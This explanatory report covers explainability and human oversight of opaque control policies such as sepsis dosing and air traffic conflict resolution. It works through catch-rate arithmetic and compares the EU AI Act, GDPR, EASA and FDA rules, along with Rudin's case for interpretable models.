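# Explanation and accuracy in opaque control policies: what regulators require and whether explanations help operators catch errors

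## What a control policy is and what explaining it means

A control policy is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action each time the state changes. A thermostat follows a very simple policy. More elaborate ones run insulin pumps that set their own doses from glucose readings, and software that proposes new headings to air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. Researchers now train such policies on data or in simulators, and the ones that perform best are often too large for anyone to read. Yet regulators in medicine, aviation and infrastructure ask that a person be able to understand, check or override what the machine proposes. A common response is to attach an explanation to each recommendation, in the hope that it will help the person in charge notice when the recommendation is wrong. Whether it does depends on the people using the system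 as much as on the software.

### An example: dosing in sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. In septic shock, its most severe form, intravenous fluids alone can't maintain the patient's blood pressure, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and doctors still debate the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

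A policy for treating sepsis takes in the patient's condition at regular intervals and returns a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) describe the patient by 38 features: 33 that change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and 5 that stay fixed. They divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. In the hourly version, the fluid levels run from nothing to 500 mL or more, and the vasopressor levels from nothing to 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute or more. Most earlier work, including the AI Clinician, used four-hour steps. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the AI Clinician as a system that sorts patients into 750 states and suggests doses for each.

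### Why a policy differs from a prediction

A control policy's outputs can change its later inputs. A dose of vasopressor changes the blood pressure that the policy receives as input an hour later, whereas a program that reports a fracture from an X-ray doesn't change the bone. Control policies therefore violate the usual assumption in statistical learning theory that cases arrive independently of earlier answers.

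Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how errors can compound in a policy that learns by copying an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert meets. One error can lead to a situation the expert never met, where the policy has no training and may err at every remaining step. Each of T steps has a probability ε of starting a run of up to T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. Sun and Tang's patient records last up to 80 hours. With hourly steps and an error rate of one per thousand, the expected number of mistakes over 80 hours would be 0.08 if errors were independent, but could reach 6.4 if they compounded.

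That is an upper bound, and many systems stay far below it. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss grows only in proportion to T when a good controller could recover from a mistake within a few steps, provided that ε is the error rate on the situations the policy itself produces. Their remedy is to run the policy, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retrain. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth without some such extra assumption, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still treats compounding errors as a practical problem. In sepsis, how quickly a mistake can be corrected probably depends on the drug. A doctor can correct an hour of too little vasopressor in the next hour, but litres of surplus fluid are harder to remove. An operator who corrects an error early can also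 spare the patient later ones.

Often nobody knows the right action. No test can check an hourly dose the way a biopsy can check a radiologist's reading. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, call the choice of vasopressor one of the few early decisions without a clear evidence-based answer. They estimated that adding epinephrine to norepinephrine, the usual first drug, lowered mortality by 9.7 percentage points in one American database and raised it by 0.7 points in another, where the uncertainty ranged from 26 points lower to 28 points higher.

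The best time to start vasopressin, another second-line drug, is just as unsettled. Guidelines suggest adding it once norepinephrine reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the policy learned in the OVISS study favoured adding it at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20, compared with 0.37 in actual practice. VASSPR, a randomised trial whose design appears in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, compares thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, both within current usual practice. If a doctor would wait until 0.37 and the policy recommends starting at 0.20, the recommendation may be an error or an improvement, and an explanation of how the policy arrived at 0.20 does not settle which.

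### What takes the place of accuracy

Without an answer key, researchers cannot calculate a policy's share of correct answers, so they measure its expected return instead. Each step yields a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole course of events, usually with later rewards counting a little less, and the expected return is the average over all the courses of events that the policy might lead to. Sun and Tang give 100 points if the patient survives and nothing otherwise. They give later rewards full weight when they evaluate a policy, so the expected return is the estimated survival rate in per cent.

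Researchers can't try an untested dosing policy on patients to measure how well it works, so they use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the result from records of what doctors did. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is a product with one factor for each decision, so after dozens of decisions a few patients have nearly all the weight. Sun and Tang's hourly policy scored 95.8 on hourly data, with an interval from 93.5 to 97.9 that includes the clinicians' score of 94.1. The test set had about 2,750 intensive care stays, but after weighting, the estimate was based on the equivalent of 48. It is therefore uncertain whether a policy like this outperforms the doctors, and any comparison with a simpler policy has the same weakness.

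### How policies become opaque

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Q-learning, a common form, estimates an action value for each action in each state, which is the return expected from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate toward the reward just received plus the highest value available in the next state. The finished policy picks the action with the highest value.

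In a small problem, a person can look up the values in a table. Thirty-eight features, most of them continuous, allow far too many combinations for that, so a neural network approximates the table. In Sun and Tang's system, one network compresses the patient's history into 128 numbers, none of which has to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. A second network turns these numbers into a value for each of the 25 actions. The training signal contains no reasons either, because it records whether a patient lived or died and nobody labels a particular dose as the right response to falling blood pressure. A policy like this is opaque (the common term is "black box") because of its size and form. A manufacturer can also make a simple policy opaque by keeping it secret, but disclosure remedies that kind of opacity.

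The first sort of opacity can be addressed in two ways. One is to use an interpretable policy, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree, a handful of if-then rules, or an equation with few terms. The other is to keep the opaque policy and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that learn a readable policy from the start and 34 that train a readable copy, or surrogate, of an opaque one. A surrogate is an interpretable policy if the hospital runs it in place of the original, and a post-hoc explanation if it only accompanies the original, in which case it can be wrong about what the original will do.

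Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes a demand for interpretability as a restriction on the set of models a designer may choose from. The best model in a restricted set can perform as well as the best in the full set, but not better. Many post-hoc methods avoid this limit on performance because they don't restrict the choice of model, but their explanations may not be reliable.

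### The main types of explanation

A hypothetical patient has low blood pressure and raised lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The policy recommends a higher vasopressor dose and no more fluid. Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much each contributed to that recommendation. In this case blood pressure contributed most, then lactate, and age hardly at all. SHAP, a common method, estimates a feature's contribution by comparing the output with and without it across many combinations of the other features. LIME, another method, varies the patient's values slightly and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. With either method, the doctor learns what the recommendation depended on, but not whether the dose is a good one.

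A comparison of action values comes closer to that. It might show an expected survival of 71% for the recommended dose and 70% for the doctor's preferred one, a small difference, or 71% against 55%, a large one. But these are the policy's own estimates, so if they are wrong for patients of this kind, the comparison will be wrong too. Some methods split the value into parts, one for each kind of reward, but this doesn't help when survival is the only reward.

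Similar training examples are recorded patients who resembled this one, shown with their doses and outcomes. Sun and Tang already search for such patients for another purpose, to estimate what clinicians would have done. The doctor can judge these cases on their merits, though much depends on how similarity is measured.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the action. For example, the policy would have left the dose alone if the patient's blood pressure had been slightly higher. The altered input has to be possible. Saulières reproduces a failure from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which one method explained why the program moved right by generating a screen on which it would have moved left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from that screen.

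Policy summaries describe the policy as a whole rather than focusing on an individual patient. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses action values to find the moments when the choice of action matters most, and shows each one with what happened before and after it.

### Who needs the explanation, and what makes it good

An explanation that helps one person may be useless to another. An operator at the bedside or the radar screen has seconds or minutes to accept or stop one recommendation, and needs an explanation that helps tell a bad recommendation from a good one. A regulator deciding on approval has months and wants to know how the policy behaves across all the patients or traffic it will meet, including rare cases. A readable tree or a policy summary suits that purpose better than a thousand feature rankings. The affected person or their family asks afterwards about a single decision, perhaps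 to contest it, and may care most about what would have changed it. Legal duties to explain also differ between these groups.

"Good" also has three meanings here. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the policy actually computes. Comprehension is whether the reader understands the policy correctly, for instance well enough to predict its next action. Effect on decisions is whether people who get the explanation decide better than people who do not. Fidelity does not guarantee comprehension. A complete printout of a network's weights has perfect fidelity, but nobody understands it. A decision tree that is itself the policy also explains itself with perfect fidelity, but one with 500 branches may be too large for readers to follow. Nor does comprehension guarantee better decisions, since a doctor can understand exactly why a policy recommended a dose and still not know whether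 to give it.

Most papers on explaining reinforcement learning don't test whether explanations help the people who use them, which is what operators most need to know. Of the 238 papers Saulières reviewed, 55 tested their method in a user study. The others can provide evidence about fidelity at most.

### Counting the errors that get through

Let p be the share of a policy's recommendations that are wrong, and let c, the catch rate, be the share of those that the operator stops or corrects. Wrong recommendations that get through then make up p(1 − c) of all recommendations. Operators also stop or change sound recommendations. If f, the false-stop rate, is the share of sound recommendations they stop or change, these needless stops make up (1 − p)f of all recommendations.

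In an invented example, an opaque policy errs in 2% of cases and operators catch 60% of its errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 0.8% of cases. An interpretable policy errs in 3% of cases, but operators catch 80% of its errors because they can follow it, which leaves 0.6%. The interpretable policy is safer despite being less accurate, as long as its catch rate, c, stays above 73.3%, the point at which 3% × (1 − c) equals 0.8%. This threshold rises quickly as the accuracy gap widens. If the opaque policy erred in only 1% of cases and operators still caught 60% of its errors, the interpretable one would need a catch rate above 86.7%.

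| Per 10,000 recommendations | Opaque policy | Interpretable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 300 |
| Missed errors | 80 | 60 |
| Needless stops if f is 5% | 490 | 485 |
| Needless stops if f is 10% | 980 | 970 |

The lower rows can change which policy is better. If a readable policy also makes operators more willing to object, so that f is 10% for it and 5% for the opaque one, the hospital has 20 fewer missed errors but 480 more needless stops, or 24 for each missed error avoided. That may be worthwhile where a needless stop means a minute's delay, but not where the operator's own choice is often worse than the policy's.

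A catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of an operator's judgement. Someone who stops 30% of recommendations at random catches 30% of the errors. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider this case for a system that is right 70% of the time. An operator who accepts seven recommendations in ten can end up anywhere between 40% and 100% correct, depending on which seven. One who cannot tell right from wrong recommendations ends up at 58% on average, worse than the system alone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, likewise treat oversight as signal detection, which means telling true signals from noise. Terms vary between papers and can mislead. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice, which is a failure to catch an error, and the rates cover only cases where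 the person at first disagreed with the machine.

Schoeffer and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer always yields the right one. With 25 possible doses, a doctor can reject a bad recommendation and still choose another bad dose. Their calculations also require deciding in advance which recommendations are wrong. In sepsis, this is feasible for obviously dangerous doses but hardly possible for the disputed middle range.

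Putting a person in the loop does not by itself ensure a high c. The European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that the mere presence of a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. The effect of explanations on c and f has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from their design. Several of the studies that Schoeffer and colleagues review found that explanations made people accept more recommendations, or fewer, whether or not the recommendations were correct, which moves c and f in the same direction.

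## What laws and regulators require

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written rules for medicine and infrastructure that encourage or require companies to explain a control policy's outputs or keep a person in charge of them. Europe's aviation regulator has proposed its own. The rules differ in who receives the explanation and what it must contain. The binding rules don't set a minimum share of errors that operators must catch, or require manufacturers to measure that share.

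### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

Most duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, so a policy that keeps an electricity grid stable would be high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an independent body must assess the product before sale. Software that recommends vasopressor doses would normally qualify this way, as a medical device.

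The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, postponed the EU's high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A dosing policy that a private hospital buys in early 2028 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the requirements.

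Annex I has two sections. Articles 13 and 14, the Act's main provisions on interpretation and oversight, apply directly only to products in Section A, which include medical devices. Section B covers civil aviation, cars, trains and, since July, machinery. For these products, the amended Act applies only Article 6(1) on classification, a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) can also apply once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the authorities who write aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. Aviation will therefore get its own version of Articles 13 and 14 only as those rules are written.

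Even for medical devices, the duties may be narrower than the Act's text suggests. A new paragraph in the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, and several others, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected. Makers of dosing software will probably argue that the medical device rules on usability and risk already cover much of Article 14. Until the Commission decides, a hospital cannot know exactly what the law will require of the software it buys.

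Under the Omnibus, software that only optimises performance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that reduces a water utility's pumping costs might therefore count as a safety component, depending on what happens when it fails.

The Commission's guidelines have not yet settled much of this. It has published draft guidelines on classification, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), of 20 July, concern Article 50, not Article 13. Article 50 covers matters such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The amended text gives no date for the separate guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but guidelines on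 how the Act fits with product law are due by 1 August 2027. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own advice on Article 14, the *Human Oversight Guideline*, based on the Act as it stood in June 2024.

### What the operator must be able to do

The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as the hospital in the sepsis example. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand.

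In these instructions, the provider must always state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. Article 13 requires less on explanation. The provider must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", and the same qualification applies to information that helps deployers interpret the output. A provider whose system does not explain individual recommendations therefore has nothing to describe under the first of these two requirements, but it must still meet the general duty of transparency.

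The accuracy of a control policy is harder to state than that of a diagnostic test, because the figure is often an off-policy estimate. Article 13 requires the information to be complete and correct as well as concise. On a natural reading, a manufacturer would not meet that requirement if it reported an estimated survival rate like Sun and Tang's without its uncertainty.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people, such as the doctor at the bedside, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be free to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system in a safe state. For a drug infusion, the safe state is rarely a dose of zero, since stopping a vasopressor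 abruptly can be more dangerous than continuing a slightly wrong dose.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this clause as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight by law. Awareness is a modest target, since a doctor who knows about automation bias can still approve a wrong dose. Article 14 has no equivalent warning about operators who distrust sound recommendations, so a design that doubled the false-stop rate would not conflict with anything in its list.

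For remote biometric identification, the Act goes further and requires two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each checker independently caught 60% of errors and either could block the action, the pair would catch 84%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people who see the same picture or the same explanation tend to make the same mistakes. The Act has no comparable check for dosing or grid control.

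Article 14 could still oblige a provider to measure catch rates, depending on how the word "effectively" is read. The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, and oversight that misses most errors does neither, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that trained users notice dangerous doses. But the detailed list describes what overseers must be *enabled* to do, which a provider can satisfy through the interface, the manual and a stop button. This second reading seems more likely in practice, because an inspector can check a stop button in minutes, while measuring a catch rate requires an experiment. Technical standards could change this by specifying tests with users.

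Article 4, a neighbouring provision on AI literacy, requires providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus added an explicit statement that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

Some lawyers recommend more than the legal text requires. DLA Piper, for example, advises deployers to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve the system. That would be useful, but an override log shows only how often operators objected. To measure what share of the system's errors operators caught, someone would also have to review the recommendations they accepted.

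### What the affected person can ask for

Patients and citizens have a separate right to an explanation after a decision is made. Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the system falls under Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital or bank could provide both without describing how the model computes its output.

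Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure, because it excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists these as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If a grid policy cuts power to a street, the residents cannot use Article 86 to find out why, although the engineers in the control room are entitled to a system they can oversee.

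The Article 86 right to an explanation is also of little use in the other main cases, medical dosing and air traffic control. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, whereas dosing software is normally high-risk as a medical device under Annex I. Annex III does not list air traffic control. So a septic patient's family, a person with an automated insulin pump and a passenger on a rerouted flight would probably have to rely on other law.

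It is also unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, which does not contain Article 86. But the Chapter III rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. People may therefore already have the right formally, while deployers can dispute that it covers any system yet.

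Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The main law that may already provide it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. According to AlgoSoc, Article 86 matters only to the extent that these provisions leave a person without an explanation.

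The EU Court of Justice clarified what "meaningful information" requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

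The ruling requires an explanation that the customer can follow and that describes what was actually done with the data. An explanation from a surrogate model would be hard to defend if the surrogate's output for that customer differed from the original model's.

How far these rules apply to a control policy depends on what a human does between its output and the action. A dose that a doctor has considered and approved is not a solely automated decision, but an insulin pump that adjusts itself every few minutes comes much closer to making one. In an earlier case, described in Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, the Court found that a credit score can itself be the decision if another company draws strongly on it. By analogy, if a hospital's doctors approve every recommended dose within seconds, the recommendation might count as the decision, although no court has yet applied this reasoning to a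 treatment.

### Aviation: levels of automation and a proposal still in progress

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to turn the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules. On 10 November 2025, it published its first proposal for comment, a notice of proposed amendment called NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) lists the proposal's focus as assurance, human factors and ethics.

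EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to the human. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without direct contact with the user and without a link to decisions.
- Level 1 systems help a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
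- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

A tool that proposes a new heading for the air traffic controller to accept or reject belongs at Level 1. If the same software sent the instruction directly to the aircraft while the controller watched, it would be at Level 2. The underlying policy could be identical, but if the controller fails to respond, the conflict stays unresolved at Level 1, whereas the policy's instruction goes through at Level 2.

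EASA also separates explanations by audience. Its Concept Paper, Issue 02, the 2024 guidance on which the rulemaking builds, covers explainability in two chapters. The chapter on explainability during development and after operations is part of the material on assurance, which engineers and authorities use to establish that a system works as intended. The chapter on operational explainability is grouped with other human-factors chapters, including those on teamwork between people and AI and on managing errors.

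The human-factors part of the framework is more balanced than Article 14 of the AI Act. EASA notes that operators may trust a system too little as well as too much, so both the catch rate and the false-stop rate matter to it. It wants the human role to be workable, with training, alerts, override and recovery, and doesn't consider having a person in the loop enough on its own. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A simulator study would be a good way to answer that. In its outline of the framework, however, EASA doesn't set a rate that applicants must meet on this question, and it accepts that the level of explanation should fit the situation.

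The rules have two large gaps for control policies. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning, the usual way to train the policies discussed here, to a later extension, Unmanned Airspace reports. As a first step, EASA proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June 2026. The proposal, which is draft guidance rather than a rule, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 and was open for comment until 12 August.

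The second gap is that EASA has not yet adapted the rules for each branch of aviation to AI. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, provide for changes to the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and controller licensing, among many others. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to begin that work, but its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list the proposal at the end of May, and the agency's September conference paper mentions only the first. A company that wants approval for a conflict-resolution policy trained by reinforcement learning must therefore negotiate with the authorities case by case, with the concept papers as a guide.

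The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. In the consultation, it took the position that "black box" systems are unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA lists the limits of human comprehension of complex models among the challenges its guidance must deal with, which suggests that the agency does not intend to exclude such models.

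### The American test: can a clinician check the basis?

In US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether users can check its recommendations. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device in 2016, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as laboratory results and patient records. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it must also support or give recommendations to a healthcare professional, and it must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation and not rely primarily on the software.

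The fourth criterion is the independent-review test. The FDA's current guidance on it is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). To pass, a manufacturer should disclose in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs and their required quality, how the algorithm was developed and on what data, and the results and limits of its clinical validation. CITI Program lists these items along with patient-specific information, such as missing or unusual inputs.

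Most of that describes the software in general. A doctor could learn from it that a sepsis policy was trained on intensive care stays in one American hospital, and that elderly patients were well represented, but not whether the recommended dose is sensible for a particular patient. The information on unusual inputs is more likely to expose an error in an individual case. For example, a doctor who saw that the policy had treated a missing lactate result as normal could discount the recommendation.

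The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions generally fails the test, because clinicians have no time to review the basis for the software's output. The 2022 guidance put this limit under the third criterion. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), says that the 2026 version moves it to the fourth but leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged. According to the *National Law Review*, one passage of the new guidance still attaches the limit to the third criterion, perhaps by oversight, and the agency will also consider how automated the software is. The FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

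Hourly vasopressor dosing in septic shock would probably count as time-critical, so a sepsis policy would likely be regulated as a device even if its recommendations came with good explanations. A policy that suggested a change to a stable patient's long-term medication would be more likely to be exempt. An automated insulin pump is not exempt, because it acts on a sensor signal and delivers the drug without a professional's decision.

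A product that fails the test can still be sold, but the manufacturer has to take it through the FDA's process for devices, where evidence of safety and performance can support an opaque algorithm. A company that passes by making its software reviewable can sell it without the FDA first checking whether the explanations are faithful or whether doctors use them. This is sensible if doctors review the basis for the software's recommendations and catch errors, but if they mostly glance at the explanation and accept, the exemption removes FDA review without adding another safeguard. The exemption depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to enable, so it doesn't require a study of how doctors behave.

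### The regimes compared

| Rule | Who gets the information | What it must cover | Measured effect on operators required? | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use outputs; accuracy, limits, risks | No | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I, Section A) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Capacities, limits, outputs, automation bias | No rate; oversight must be "effective" | Same dates as Article 13 |
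| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Since 2 August 2026 on paper; effect before December 2027 doubtful |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person whose data are used | The procedure and principles actually applied | No | In force; Court ruling of February 2025 |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Users, organisations and authorities | Function, limits, assumptions, outputs | No rate in EASA's outline; human role must be workable | Proposal; reinforcement learning and branch rules to follow |
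| US decision-support exemption | The healthcare professional | The basis of each recommendation | No; the test concerns intended use | In force; guidance of 29 January 2026 |

### Does the law ban black boxes?

People sometimes claim that European law, or regulation in general, forbids opaque models in high-stakes settings. The best support for this in the AI Act is *Recital 72* (Future of Life Institute), part of the Act's preamble. It cites concerns about opacity and complexity and states that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. Together with the unconditional first sentence of Article 13, this could be read to exclude a policy whose inner workings nobody can follow.

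The operative articles of the EU AI Act do not ban opaque models. A recital can help to interpret a provision but cannot create a duty, and Article 13 requires that deployers can interpret the system's *output*. For a recommended dose, that might mean knowing what the number refers to, for which patients the policy was validated, how uncertain it is and when to disregard it. A hospital can know all of that about a neural network with millions of weights. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that some lawful systems cannot be understood without them. Article 13's clause on explanatory capabilities applies only "where applicable", which would be hard to explain if opaque models were banned, since every permitted system would then have such capabilities by design.

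The other regimes are similar. The American exemption only determines how closely the FDA reviews a product before sale. The Court's GDPR ruling requires a company to explain a result in terms the person can understand, but lets the company choose the model. In aviation, EASA asks for more evidence the more people rely on a system, and accepts that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This is one of several ways that checking or testing can substitute for understanding how a system works.

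The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed that nobody be allowed to use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. None of these laws contains that rule, and a manufacturer does not have to show that it looked for an interpretable alternative. But it would breach Articles 13 and 14, once they apply, if it sold a high-risk dosing policy with no description of its limits, no means for doctors to interpret the recommended doses, or no way for doctors to overrule them.

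## Theorems and benchmarks on the performance cost of interpretability

To apply Rudin's proposed rule to a control policy, a regulator would need to know how much return the interpretable policy gives up. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, the cost of interpretability is:

cost = (highest J(π) among all policies) − (highest J(π) among interpretable policies)

The cost is never negative. It depends on the task, on the reward, and on which policies count as interpretable.

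Researchers rarely know either maximum, so they compare two trained policies, both of which usually fall somewhat short of their maximums. Suppose the opaque policy ends up 3 points below the best achievable return, and the interpretable one 8 points below the best in its class. The measured gap is then 5 points larger than the true gap. A poor method for training trees therefore exaggerates how much performance is lost to interpretability. If the network is poorly trained, the interpretable policy can even score higher than the opaque one.

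### The cost depends on the class chosen

Suppose a policy receives two numbers, x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and should act whenever x is greater than y. On a square with x along the bottom and y up the side, the policy should act everywhere below the diagonal. An ordinary decision tree tests one number at a time, so its boundaries are all horizontal or vertical, and it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. One simple version divides the square into n columns of equal width and gives each column its own threshold for y.

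The best threshold for a column is halfway between the heights at which the diagonal enters and leaves it. The tree is then wrong in two triangles per column. Their legs are 1/(2n) long, so each has an area of 1/(8n²), and over all n columns the errors cover 1/(4n) of the square. A single linear test, x − y > 0, makes no errors.

If acting earns x − y and not acting earns nothing, those errors lose the staircase 1/(4n²) of the best possible return. The loss is small because the errors occur only near the diagonal, where the two choices earn nearly the same.

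| Policy | Leaves | States decided wrongly | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 5 columns | 10 | 5% | 1% |
| Tree with 25 columns | 50 | 1% | 0.04% |
| One linear test | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Requiring an interpretable policy reduces performance here if only small single-feature trees count as interpretable, but not if linear rules count too. Linear rules are not always easier to read, though. Comparing two numbers is easy, but a test on a weighted sum of Sun and Tang's 38 patient features is also a single linear rule, and few doctors could check it at the bedside.

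The disagreement rate can also understate the loss in performance. A tree that chooses the same action as the best policy in 99% of traffic situations could still be dangerous if two aircraft are converging in the other 1%.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models usually perform almost as well as black boxes and that post-hoc explanations are a bad substitute for them. Her claim about performance mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, diagnoses and laboratory values. On such data, she writes, neural networks and other complex classifiers often do no better than short rule lists or simple linear models.

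Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A rule list that a computer learned from Florida data has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS and the rule list have similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

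This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret formula had no advantage over a public one.

Her work on power cables in New York City is more informative. Her team tried to predict failures in the electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains, which a benchmark on a fixed dataset doesn't measure, came when the researchers could read a model, notice that something in it made no sense, and correct the data.

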